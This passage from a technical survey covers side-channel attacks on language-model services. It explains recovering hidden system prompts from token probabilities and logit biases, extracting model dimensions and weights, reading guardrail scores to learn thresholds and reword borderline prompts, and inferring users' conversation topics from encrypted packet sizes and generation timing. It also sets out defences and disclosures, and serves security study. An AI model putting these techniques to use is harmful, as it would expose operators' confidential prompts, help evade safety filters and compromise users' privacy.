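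## Hidden prompts inferred from token probabilities

Token probabilities give information about a hidden prompt because the model calculates them from its whole context, including instructions the user never sees. An outsider can use them without guessing the prompt first, whereas a prompt cache can only confirm text that has already been guessed. With enough training examples, a second model can learn to reconstruct an approximate prompt from those probabilities, and sometimes the exact one.

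### Why the next token depends on the whole prompt

At each step, a language model condenses everything in its context into a list of numbers called the hidden state. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, by multiplying the hidden state by a set of weights specific to that token. If $h$ is the hidden state and $w_i$ are the weights for token $i$, the logit and the probability are

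$$\ell_i = w_i \cdot h, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Suppose one shop's chatbot has the hidden instruction "Never discuss refunds" and another's has "Never discuss prices". A user types "Hello" and both answer "Hi", but the first model may have given the word "refund" a probability of 0.00003 and the second 0.00001. The word is very unlikely to appear in either reply, so only someone who can read the probabilities will notice the difference.

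In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested how far into a text an earlier word still affects the next-token probabilities. They took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the probabilities before and after. A standard measure of the difference, which depends mostly on the likeliest tokens, can fall to zero when the changed word is far back in the text. But the researchers still found differences when they compared the probabilities bit by bit. Much of the information about earlier words is in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens.

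### Training a second model to recover the prompt

Morris and colleagues used the term "language model inversion" for recovering a prompt from a model's token probabilities. They collected 2.33 million prompts, gave them to Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, and recorded the probabilities of all 32,000 tokens that could come next. They then trained a second model, the inverter, to write the prompt from those probabilities alone. The inverter was a version of T5, a small language model that takes a sequence of words as input, so the researchers cut the list of probabilities into 42 pieces and converted each piece into the form in which T5 receives a word.

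The inverter exactly recovered 27% of previously unseen prompts from the base version of Llama 2 and 23% from the chat version. Many of the other reconstructions had the right topic and sentence structure but the wrong names. For example, a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* became one about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. An outsider can't spot such a mistake by reading the reconstruction, because the inverter always writes fluent text, but they could send it to the same model and check whether the model produces the same probabilities.

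The researchers also tried 20 ways of asking the model for its prompt. The best recovered 37% of prompts from the basic model but none from the chat model, whose training discourages it from repeating its instructions. An inverter trained on the model's text instead of its probabilities recovered no prompts exactly.

The inverter worked well only if it received nearly all of the 32,000 probabilities. It also did worse on models it hadn't been trained on, even closely related ones. The inverter trained on the basic 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 score for individual tokens of 78% on that model, but only 55% on the 13-billion-parameter version and 53% on the 70-billion-parameter version.

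### Using several steps of the answer

The probabilities for the first token of a reply may reveal little about a part of the prompt that affects only later tokens. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) therefore gave their inverter the probabilities from up to 64 consecutive tokens, which they had to compress first to make the method practical.

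The compression loses almost nothing because the probabilities all come from the same hidden state, which is much shorter than the vocabulary. Take the logarithm of one token's probability and subtract that of a fixed reference token $r$. The sum in the denominator cancels, leaving

$$\log p_i - \log p_r = (w_i - w_r) \cdot h$$

Each difference is one linear equation for the hidden state. If the hidden state has $D$ numbers, $D$ independent equations determine it, and with it every other probability. In a toy model with two numbers in its hidden state and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, three probabilities give two differences, which would be enough to determine all 1,000 probabilities. The outsider doesn't need to know the weights, because the inverter can learn to use the differences directly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, Nazir and colleagues estimate that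 about 4,600 probabilities per step would be enough.

The table shows how often each method recovered the whole prompt. Of the three sets of prompts, only the general set resembled those used in training. Anthropic had collected the conversation prompts for research on making assistants helpful and harmless.

| Target model and method | General prompts | Code prompts | Conversation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
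| Llama 2 Chat, Morris and colleagues | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat, Nazir and colleagues | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, Nazir and colleagues | 32.6% | 21.6% | 5.1% |

With only one step, the new method did about as well as the old one on Llama 2 Chat's general prompts, so the improvement came from the additional steps. These helped most with code. An inverter trained on 16 steps recovered 23% of the code prompts when given 16 steps and 57% when given 32. Some of the extra information is also in the text that any user can read, because chat models tend to paraphrase a request as they answer it. But the best earlier method, which used only text, recovered 17% of the code prompts, which suggests that the probabilities helped a great deal.

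Llama 3's rates are lower partly because the setup was smaller, with an inverter trained on 16 steps and tested on 32. Llama 2 Chat scored 45.4% on general prompts in the same setup, so most of the gap must have another cause. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety training makes it harder to invert.

System prompts were also much harder to recover. On two public collections, the inverter's F1 scores for individual tokens were 38% and 34%, rising to 51% and 44% after further training on 50 examples from each collection. That is enough to guess what a chatbot is for, but usually not how its rules are worded. Real system prompts can also be far longer than the ones in these experiments, which Morris and colleagues limited to 64 tokens. The shortest agent prompt discussed in the previous section had 1,559.

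An inverter has to be trained for its target. Nazir and colleagues' inverter had an F1 score of 38% on Mistral 7B, a model from another company, compared with 61% for the text-based method. Training a new inverter takes about 2 million prompts and their probabilities, which are easy to collect from a model on one's own computer. If a commercial service revealed four probabilities per request, collecting 4,600 probabilities per training prompt, for one step only, would take 2.3 billion requests in total.

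Prompts given to open models are therefore the most exposed. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) assumes that the outsider has a copy of the model, and notes that companies such as Qwen and DeepSeek both publish their models and run them as a service. Its method uses only the text the service returns, not the token probabilities.

The outsider must also receive the probabilities but not the prompt. A company that rents a model usually doesn't qualify, because it wrote the system prompt itself. Its customers could qualify if the company passed the probabilities on to them.

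### Measuring a probability that the service doesn't list

Most interfaces list only the few most likely tokens, but a method that needs thousands of probabilities can still work on some of them because they let customers set a logit bias. This is a number that the service adds to a token's logit before the model chooses the next token. On OpenAI's scale, a bias of -100 normally bans a token and a bias of 100 makes the model choose it.

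Adding a bias $b$ multiplies a token's weight in the calculation by $e^b$ and leaves the others unchanged. A token with probability $p$ therefore rises to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^b}{1 - p + p\,e^b}$$

If the service reports $p'$, the customer can solve for the original probability:

$$p = \frac{p'}{e^b(1-p') + p'}$$

With $b = 5$, $e^b$ is about 148, so a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.129. That may put the token among the five most likely, in which case the formula recovers the original 0.001. Finlayson's *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* explains how repeating this for each token reveals the whole distribution.

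A very large bias pushes almost any token into the list but also brings $p'$ so close to 1 that rounding errors ruin the result. The solution is to leave the most likely token unbiased and use it as a reference. If $p_r$ and $p'_r$ are its probabilities before and after the bias, then

$$\log p = \log p' - b + \log p_r - \log p'_r$$

Each reply that lists five tokens then gives one reference and four new probabilities, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests.

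The customer can find the ratio of two tokens' probabilities from the text alone, by trying different biases on the less likely token until the output switches to it. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.6 and the other has 0.001, the switch happens once the bias exceeds $\log(0.6/0.001)$, or about 6.4. This takes more requests than using returned probabilities and works best if the service always returns the most likely token.

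### From probabilities to model dimensions

In March 2024, two groups published papers reporting that they had used these methods to measure the size of the hidden state in OpenAI's models, a figure OpenAI had kept secret. This size, also called the model's width, often indicates roughly how large the whole model is.

The calculation relies on the same relationship as the compression. If the hidden state has two numbers, every list of logits is a combination of two basic lists, so at most two of the lists can be independent. An outsider can therefore find the width by sending different prompts and counting the independent lists until the count stops rising.

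Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried this on six open models, where they could check the answer. They were off by at most one in five cases. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but in practice uses only 757 dimensions, the number they found. With OpenAI's permission, they then measured five of its commercial models:

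| Model | Width | Cost of the requests |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed all five results and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers also recovered the weights of the final layer of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12, up to a mathematical transformation that can't be determined from the outputs. They saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to extend the method to the rest of the model.

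Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo and found a width of about 4,600 to 4,650. They considered this an overestimate because any faulty list would look like an extra dimension, and they settled on 4,096 because widths are usually powers of two. The 4,096 figure is a guess, and OpenAI didn't always use powers of two, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536.

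For hidden prompts, these findings matter mainly because they reduce the number of probabilities that have to be measured. Once somebody has worked out which lists of logits a model can produce, a few thousand probabilities determine the rest of any new list. Only one person has to do this preparatory work, because others can reuse it.

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces. Customers noticed OpenAI's change in early March 2024. One reported on the company's developer forum that biases still influenced the model's choice of token but no longer altered the returned probabilities (*Logit_bias does not work now*). In another thread, a customer pointed out that OpenAI now listed the top 20 tokens instead of the top 5 (*Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*). The formula for $p$ no longer helps with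 such an interface, because a bias can't bring an unlisted token into the list.

### What OpenAI's interface offers now

OpenAI's developer reference still documents token probabilities and biases, and in July 2026 the company's help pages still explained how to use biases to discourage or ban particular words. A customer can therefore still search for the bias at which the model starts to output a given token, at least where the model supports biases.

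OpenAI warns that support for options can differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. It is also retiring older models that answer directly, and has scheduled the main versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for shutdown on 14 January 2027. An option listed in the general reference may not be available for every model, so someone who wants to know whether an app could leak its prompt in this way has to check the model it uses.

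The search also takes many requests. The best version that Carlini and colleagues developed without access to probabilities took 3.7 requests per value, compared with 0.25 when biases and probabilities could be combined. Measuring 4,600 values for one step of a reply would therefore take about 17,000 requests instead of 1,150. Random variation makes the search harder still. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's service returned slightly different probabilities for identical requests, possibly because different machines handled them.

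### Graded scores from a filter

Some guardrails are language models, and their verdicts come from token probabilities. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained Meta's guardrail to begin its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token. The operator can use the word the model chooses, or treat the probability of "unsafe" as a score and block everything above a threshold. According to Inan and colleagues, most content moderation services also produce scores, often one for each category of harmful content.

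A sender who sees a prompt's score can tell how close it came to the threshold. Suppose a guardrail blocks anything that scores 0.50 or higher, and two prompts score 0.97 and 0.52. The verdicts show only that both were blocked, but the scores also show that the second was borderline. The sender can then see whether rewording a prompt raised or lowered its score, even if the verdict stayed the same. A score with two decimals has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits, compared with one bit for a verdict.

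Scores and verdicts together also reveal the threshold. If a prompt that scores 0.49 passes and one that scores 0.51 doesn't, the threshold lies between them. Its position shows how cautious the operator is. *ReGA* (2025), which gives safer prompts higher scores, describes two ways to set it. One picks the value that sorts a set of labelled examples most accurately. The other uses the lowest score of any safe example, so that the filter blocks as few harmless prompts as possible.

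A service's guardrail scores reveal less if outsiders can calculate them on their own. Meta has published Llama Guard, so anyone can run the standard version privately and get its scores. A service's scores reveal more if the operator has retrained the guardrail or written a new list of forbidden categories. Llama Guard receives that list as part of its prompt, so its scores depend on hidden text, just as a chatbot's token probabilities do.

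An outsider who can set token biases on a guardrail could work out its score from the verdicts alone, even if the reply omits the score. If "safe" has a probability of 0.69 and "unsafe" 0.30, a bias of about 0.83 on "unsafe" makes the two equally likely, and any larger bias changes the verdict. Operators have little reason to accept biases, since customers who only need a verdict don't need to adjust the guardrail's tokens.

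### Limiting probabilities without losing their uses

Developers use token probabilities to judge how confident a model is, classify texts and set their own thresholds, and auditors can use them to detect changes to a service. Finlayson and colleagues point out that if a model's probabilities change while the set of probability lists it can produce stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. Customers could detect such a change without learning what the prompt says.

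Listing only the top few tokens keeps most of these uses, since someone who sorts texts into five categories rarely needs the probability of the 10,000th most likely word. It is also effective against inversion, because the inverter built by Morris and colleagues did poorly until it had almost the whole distribution. However, they tested this only for a single step, and the 20-token lists from all the steps of a long answer contain more information than one list.

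Rounding is less dependable. If a service rounds log probabilities to one decimal, the reported probabilities are off by at most about 5%, which hardly matters to a developer checking the model's confidence. Unlike random noise, the error can't be averaged out by repeating the request. But rounding hides only small differences. In the example of the two shops, "refund" was three times as probable in one as in the other, and that difference would still show. If the service also applied biases to the reported values, an outsider could recover the lost precision by raising the bias gradually and noting when the rounded figure changes. For filter scores, rounding to one decimal reduces the maximum information from 6.7 bits to 3.5, which is still more than a verdict reveals.

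Preventing customers from using biases and probabilities together gives the most protection for the least inconvenience. Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack is ten times cheaper when a customer can combine them. Most people who set a bias want to influence the text and don't need to see the altered probabilities. One exception was the customer who reported OpenAI's change, who had been using large biases to limit the list to the tokens they were interested in. The longer list of 20 may partly make up for losing that option.

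Removing biases would also stop the slower search, but developers use them to ban words and to keep answers in a required format. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing them with a list of banned tokens, which would still let developers ban words and would preserve some control over format. They also considered limiting how many biased requests the service accepts for any one prompt. To stop people from spreading requests over several accounts, the service would have to keep a shared record of everyone's prompts, which creates a privacy risk already seen in the image filter Blacklight.

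Operators can use the full distribution internally without sending it to anyone. *ProbGuard* (2026) uses the probabilities of an answer's first ten tokens to estimate how likely the rest is to be unsafe, so the service can stop the answer early. In the paper's tests, this reduced the success rate of six kinds of attack to 1% or less. An app can likewise read the probabilities its provider returns and remove them before passing the reply to the user.

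Morris and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof way to protect a prompt was to return nothing but text and always choose the most likely token. This hides the probabilities, but later work has shown that text alone can also reveal prompts. In the comparison by Nazir and colleagues, the text-based method exactly recovered 21% of the general prompts to Llama 2 Chat, nearly as many as Morris and colleagues had recovered from probabilities.

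## Conversation topics inferred from encrypted packet sizes

The outsiders in the previous sections learned about secrets by sending their own requests. Someone watching a network sends nothing and sees only the size and timing of encrypted packets, but when a chatbot streams its answer, the packet sizes depend on the words in the answer.

### From packet sizes to token lengths

TLS adds a roughly constant number of bytes, $C$, to each message:

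$$\text{size(encrypted)} = \text{size(plain)} + C$$

In the older CBC mode, padding often made two encrypted messages the same size even when one was a few letters longer. Newer methods such as AES-GCM don't need padding, so one extra letter makes the encrypted message one byte longer.

A service that sends each token in its own packet reveals the length of every token, whereas sending the whole answer at once would reveal only its total length. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also runs language models for customers, gave an example in March 2024, in which it recorded a model's reply to "tell me something about portugal". The first packet was 95 bytes long and carried the four-letter token "Port". The second was 93 bytes and carried the two-letter token "ug". Each packet therefore contained 91 bytes in addition to the token, so a watcher can subtract 91 from each packet's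 size to get the token's length.

Anyone can find the fixed part by using the service and examining their own traffic. Some services repeated the whole answer so far in every message, so the watcher only had to subtract each message's size from the next one's.

### From token lengths to text

Many different texts have the same token lengths. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "She has a ... and a ...", where a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun are missing. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so almost 800,000 sentences are possible. But most of them would be odd, and chatbots write in a predictable style. The researchers therefore treated the problem as translation and trained language models to turn lists of token lengths into English.

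The researchers first split each list of token lengths into segments of about a sentence. Tokenizers usually attach the space before a word to the word, so even "a" has a length of 2, and a token of length 1 is almost certainly a punctuation mark. One model then predicted the text of the first segment from its lengths. A second model predicted each later segment from its lengths and the text of the segment before. Each model generated several candidates, and the researchers kept the one with the highest probability. In one example, the lengths 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1 stood for "I need more details about your rash." The reconstruction had "some" instead of "more", a word of the same length.

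The March 2024 preprint reported that the method accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%. In the version that Weiss and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference that August, the figures were 27% and 53%. Those later figures cover only the first segment of each answer, where chatbots tend to use stock phrases and often restate the question. The attack did worse under less favourable conditions:

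| Test | Topic inferred |
|---|---|
| First segment, GPT-4 | 53% |
| Whole answer | 38% |
| First segment, topics unlike those in the training data | 28% |
| First segment, OpenAI's API sending tokens in pairs | 18% |
| First segment, attack model trained on ordinary web text | 5% |

The researchers counted a topic as inferred if a similarity score between the real and reconstructed text exceeded 0.5. They chose this threshold after asking 100 people to judge 50 pairs of sentences. Under this generous threshold, a reconstruction that said alcohol harmed sleep patterns counted as a success, even though the real sentence was about harm to the liver. In another success, the model replaced "mental focus and productivity" with "weight loss and inflammation". An eavesdropper would have learned that the conversation was about health but been wrong about the user's concern.

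Cloudflare reproduced the results on the researchers' own examples but found that accuracy varied greatly with other prompts and models. It also pointed out that the attacker can't compare a guess with the real text. A reconstructed sentence may therefore be fluent but entirely wrong. Someone who reconstructs a hidden prompt from token probabilities can test the guess by sending it to the model and comparing the output.

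### Recognising one topic in the traffic

A watcher doesn't need to reconstruct any text to learn whether people are discussing a particular subject. McDonald and Bar Or tested this at Microsoft in *Whisper Leak* (2025), with the legality of money laundering as the target topic. They used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about it and sent each version 100 times. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They inserted extra spaces at random so that prompt caches wouldn't affect the timing.

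For each of 28 commercially hosted models, the researchers recorded the size of every encrypted message and the time since the one before. They then trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the target topic:

- LightGBM combines many small decision trees.
- An LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, processes the sizes and times in order.
- A version of the language model BERT treats sizes and times as words, after sorting each into 50 ranges.

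They tested the classifiers on 20 versions of the question that they had left out of the training data.

They scored the results by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the target topic, and recall is the share of target conversations that the classifier flags. Making a classifier less strict usually raises recall but lowers precision. The AUPRC summarises this trade-off over all levels of strictness, and a perfect classifier scores 100%.

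The best classifier scored above 98% for 12 of the 28 models and above 97% for 17. (The paper's text gives 17 models above 98%, which doesn't match its table.) Scores were lowest for two Amazon models and Microsoft's Phi-3.5, at 71% to 78%, and were 82% to 84% for three Google models. How a provider sends the text also matters, because the score for GPT-4o mini was 98.6% at OpenAI and 93.4% at Microsoft.

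Packet sizes usually revealed more about the conversation topic than timing did. For Mistral Large, an LSTM scored 100.0% with sizes alone and 64.3% with timing alone. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at a time, timing was slightly more useful than size.

### What one target in 10,000 means for false alarms

These scores come from tests in which target conversations were common, but few people ask a chatbot about money laundering on a given day. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated how the classifiers would do with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target. If a classifier has recall $r$ and wrongly flags a share $f$ of unrelated conversations, its precision is

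$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + 10{,}000\,f}$$

At a recall of 20%, precision depends almost entirely on how rare false alarms are:

| False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 unrelated conversations | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% |

A classifier that is wrong about only one unrelated conversation in 1,000 would therefore accuse about 50 people for every one it correctly identified.

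McDonald and Bar Or report 100% precision at 20% recall for 17 of the 28 models, and at 50% recall for only eight. They calculated these figures for a ratio of 10,000 unrelated conversations per target, using the false-alarm rate from a much smaller test rather than running a test at that ratio.

The test seems to have included only about 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the 11,716. One false alarm among that many would give a precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, which is exactly the figure the paper lists for four models. A precision of 100% therefore seems to mean no false alarms in roughly 2,343 conversations. At the 95% confidence level, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 in 780, which would reduce precision at 20% recall to about 1.5%. The result shows that false alarms were rare, but not that they were rare enough for surveillance at this ratio.

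The test was also easier than real surveillance in other ways. The held-out questions were paraphrases of those used in training, and most asked whether money laundering was illegal, so the classifier may have learned to recognise one kind of answer rather than all conversations about money laundering. Few random Quora questions resemble the target topic, whereas real traffic would include questions about tax evasion and bank compliance. The researchers recorded single questions on cloud computers, so their data lacked the long conversations and unreliable connections of ordinary use.

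Some of these differences could help the watcher, because longer conversations contain more packets and somebody who returns to a subject gives the watcher several chances to notice. More training data also improved the classifiers in an extended test with 121,111 conversations. In a blog post about its study *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft calls the precision figures projections but considers the threat practical.

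According to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, there was no indication that anyone had used Whisper Leak outside the laboratory. This is weak reassurance, because recording packets leaves no trace at the service.

### Padding, grouping and injected packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. Random padding adds a string of random length to each message. Grouping sends several tokens together. Packet injection adds fake messages at random moments. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, which the researchers chose because it was both easy to attack and hard to defend:

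| Defence | AUPRC without it | AUPRC with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding (Microsoft's version) | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Groups of five tokens (simulated) | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in bursts |
| Injected packets (simulated) | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

None of these defences removed the leak. Padding hides the lengths of individual tokens well but hides their average less well. If each token gets between 0 and 36 random characters, the padding has a standard deviation of about 10.7 characters, which is longer than most tokens. Over an answer of 400 tokens, the uncertainty in the average token length falls to $10.7/\sqrt{400}$, or about half a character. The watcher can also still count and time the packets. On messages of about 95 bytes, this padding would increase traffic by roughly a fifth.

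Grouping tokens worked much better for most of the other models. In the simulations, groups of five or more removed most of the risk, and the researchers don't know why GPT-4o mini was an exception. But Alibaba's models already sent about four tokens at a time and the attack still scored 99% against them, so the right group size has to be found for each service. Injecting packets also had uneven results. When the attack used only packet sizes, its score fell from 90% to 72% for Grok 3 mini but didn't fall for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

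Microsoft says that padding reduced the attack on Azure to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. The attack still scored 92.9% with padding, but that score is a poor guide to performance when targets are rare. In the main experiment, before Microsoft added padding, the attack scored 93.4% on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini. Yet with one target in 10,000 conversations, its precision at 10% recall was only 2.3%, or about 42 false alarms for every correct detection. Microsoft's judgement is therefore plausible. However, at 5% recall the attack on the same unpadded model had a precision of 100%, and the paper gives no such estimates for padded traffic.

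Sending all packets at the same size and a constant rate would protect users far better, but it would use much more bandwidth and delay the text. Sending the whole answer at once hides the length of each token but not the length of the answer, and users can no longer read the text as it is generated. Microsoft suggests that worried users turn streaming off where they can, avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks and use a VPN. A VPN hides which service a person is using from the local network, but leaves packet sizes mostly unchanged.

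### Which providers adopted which defence

Weiss and colleagues warned the affected companies in February 2024. Most acknowledged the problem and patched their systems within a month, but Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic didn't respond to repeated messages over six weeks. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. Some declined to change anything and others never replied. These providers added protection after one of the two warnings:

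| Provider | Defence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Random padding in a field called "p" | March 2024 |
| OpenAI | Random padding in a field called "obfuscation" | August 2025 |
| xAI | Not described | August 2025 |
| Mistral | Padding in a field called "p" | September 2025 |
| Microsoft Azure | Same as OpenAI | October 2025 |

When McDonald and Bar Or ran their tests, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already grouping tokens, probably to reduce the number of messages and screen updates. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time and Claude 3 Haiku about six.

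OpenAI appears in the table for 2025 even though it had responded to the first warning, because its website and its API had different protection. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NetEcho* that the chat websites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google combined and padded their messages so thoroughly that a watcher saw only packets of several thousand bytes. Of seven common arrangements, they considered only this one fully defended. The companies' APIs were less protected, sending only about two tokens at a time.

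### Stronger attacks on other companies' apps

Padding protects only the connection that carries it. Many companies build a chatbot by renting a model through an API and passing its answers to their users. The app receives the padded text, extracts the answer and often sends it one token at a time over a second encrypted connection. Someone on the user's Wi-Fi sees only that second connection, where every token length is visible again.

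Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by training a classifier to choose among ten medical or ten legal topics, where guessing would be right 10% of the time:

| Service | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chat website | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o through the API | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| App built on a GPT model | 92.0% | 89.2% |

The API's grouping made the attack harder, but most of that protection disappeared in the app.

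They then built NetEcho to try to reconstruct whole conversations. The attacker first has conversations with the app the victim uses and records the traffic. NetEcho finds the recorded conversations whose traffic most resembles the victim's, and a language model writes an answer that fits the observed lengths. Another model guesses the victim's question. The attacker sends that question to the app, compares the new traffic with the victim's and improves the guess. This comparison indirectly checks the reconstruction, a check that Cloudflare had noted was missing from the earlier attack.

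On average, NetEcho recovered about 70% of the information in a conversation, including the user's question. The apps had narrow purposes, though. The medical questions, for example, followed a fixed structure and asked which disease on a list best matched some symptoms. An attacker who knows the format has much less to guess than one watching a general chatbot.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) report newer evidence that padding alone is not enough. They ran ten open models on their own server and tried to identify which of six kinds of task a user had requested, such as writing code or summarising a text. Using only the traffic from the model to the user, they were right 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Accuracy was still 59.0% without the packet-size features and 60.1% without the timing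 features, so a defence that hides only packet sizes or only timing leaves most of the leak in place.

A watcher could also identify the task 51.7% of the time from the size of the user's request alone, partly because people who want a summary usually paste in a long text. Padding the answer doesn't hide the size of the request. The benchmark had only 60 different prompts and included no unrelated conversations, so its accuracy figures don't show how many false alarms a watcher would get in ordinary traffic.

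A watcher also needs a suitable classifier for each service. Pouryousef and colleagues could identify, with 97.7% accuracy, which of the ten models was answering, so choosing the right classifier may not be the hard part. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, considers traffic analysis as a way for a company to monitor its own network. It notes that the company would need a recording point and separately trained models for each agent and provider, and would get only a probable answer that doesn't identify the user or program responsible.

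### Why a prompt filter can't prevent this

An input filter checks for harmful or forbidden requests, but the eavesdropper sends none, so the filter receives only the victim's prompts. If the victim asks whether money laundering is illegal, there is no reason to block the question, or for an output filter to block the answer, because both are harmless. The leak occurs afterwards, when the service divides the approved text into messages and sends them, so the filter logs would show no sign of the eavesdropping.

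Blocking sensitive topics could make them easier to detect. If a guardrail always sends the same apology, an eavesdropper may recognize the refusal from its length and packet pattern. A refusal written by the model can reveal more, because it often mentions what the user wanted. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a chatbot declining to create content "that could be used for phishing", and suggest that such recurring phrases would help their method.

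An output filter that holds back text while checking it can accidentally reduce the leak. AWS's default for Bedrock's agents is one check per 50 characters, so a filter in synchronous mode would release about 11 tokens at a time. If the service then sent those tokens as a single message, grouping them would help protect users. An operator who switched to asynchronous mode to make the chatbot feel faster would lose that protection, even though the filter's checks would stay the same.

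## Conversation content inferred from variable generation speed

Even if a chatbot's packets were all the same size, an eavesdropper could time the gaps between them. Some of those gaps depend on the text, because several methods of speeding up a language model save more time when the text is predictable.

Yan and Zhang divide the time a user waits into the time to first token (TTFT) and the gaps between later tokens. If an answer has $N$ tokens and $g_i$ is the gap before token $i$, the total is

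$$T = \text{TTFT} + \sum_{i=2}^{N} g_i$$

Attacks on prompt caches measure the time to the first token. An observer who wants to learn about the answer uses the gaps between tokens, or the total response time if the service sends the whole answer at once.

### How speculative decoding speeds up predictable text

A language model normally runs once for every token it writes. Much of that time goes on moving data through memory, so the model can check several tokens in one run almost as quickly as it can write one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, used this spare capacity to generate text in steps:

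1. A small draft model guesses the next $k$ tokens.
2. The large target model checks all the guesses in a single run.
3. The service keeps the guesses up to the first one that the target model rejects.
4. The target model adds one token of its own, either to replace the rejected guess or to follow the last accepted one.

Suppose the answer so far is "The capital of France is" and the draft model guesses "Paris", ".", "It" and "has". If the target model accepts the first two and replaces "It" with "The", the step produces three tokens. A step always produces at least one token and at most $k+1$.

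The target model accepts a guessed token if it gives the token at least as high a probability as the draft model did. If its probability $p$ is lower than the draft model's $q$, it accepts the token with probability $p/q$. Leviathan and colleagues show that, with a matching rule for choosing a replacement when a guess is rejected, the output has exactly the same probabilities as if the target model had worked alone. An observer therefore can't tell from the text that a draft model was used, but may be able to tell from the speed of generation.

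Let $a$ be the probability that the target model accepts a guess, and assume that it is the same for every guess. The first guess adds a token with probability $a$, the second with probability $a^2$ because both have to pass, and so on. Including the target model's own token, the average step produces

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k = \frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

tokens. With four guesses, this is 4.1 tokens at an acceptance rate of 0.9 and 1.9 at a rate of 0.5. If each step takes 60 milliseconds, the more predictable text appears at about 15 milliseconds per token and the less predictable text at 31.

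*Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding (2026)* cites measured acceptance rates of 0.53 to 0.82 for one large model with various draft models, which would give 2.0 to 3.5 tokens per step. The rates were higher at temperature 0 than at 1. (Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely token.)

Acceptance rates change within an answer, although assuming a constant rate is convenient for estimating average speed. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) defines the rate separately for each point in a text because the rate depends on the preceding text. Generation might be fast during a stock phrase, slow down at an unusual name and then speed up again. The watcher can compare this whole pattern with earlier recordings.

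### Telling two topics apart

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) study what a watcher could learn from these patterns. They define the problem as a game in which someone picks a statement about a conversation, such as "the user wants medical advice", and a coin toss decides whether the user sends a conversation for which it is true. If a watcher who sees only the timing can guess whether the statement is true more than half the time, the timing leaks information. This is a sensible definition of a leak, but it includes watchers who are right only 51% of the time and pose little threat.

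The researchers ran open models on their own server using five methods that generate several tokens at a time. In the first test, a simulated user asked for either the first 50 numbers in order or 50 random numbers. The researchers limited each answer to 150 tokens so that its length wouldn't reveal which request it answered. The watcher could still tell the requests apart almost perfectly with every method.

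In a more realistic test, the user asked for either medical advice or help with programming, and ChatGPT wrote the user's follow-up messages. After several exchanges, the watcher identified the topic in 89.5% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the method, compared with 50% for guessing. This is much easier than finding one sensitive topic among thousands of unrelated conversations, as McDonald and Bar Or tried to do, because the two topics were very different and the watcher knew that every conversation was about one of them.

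### Results for ChatGPT and Claude in 2024

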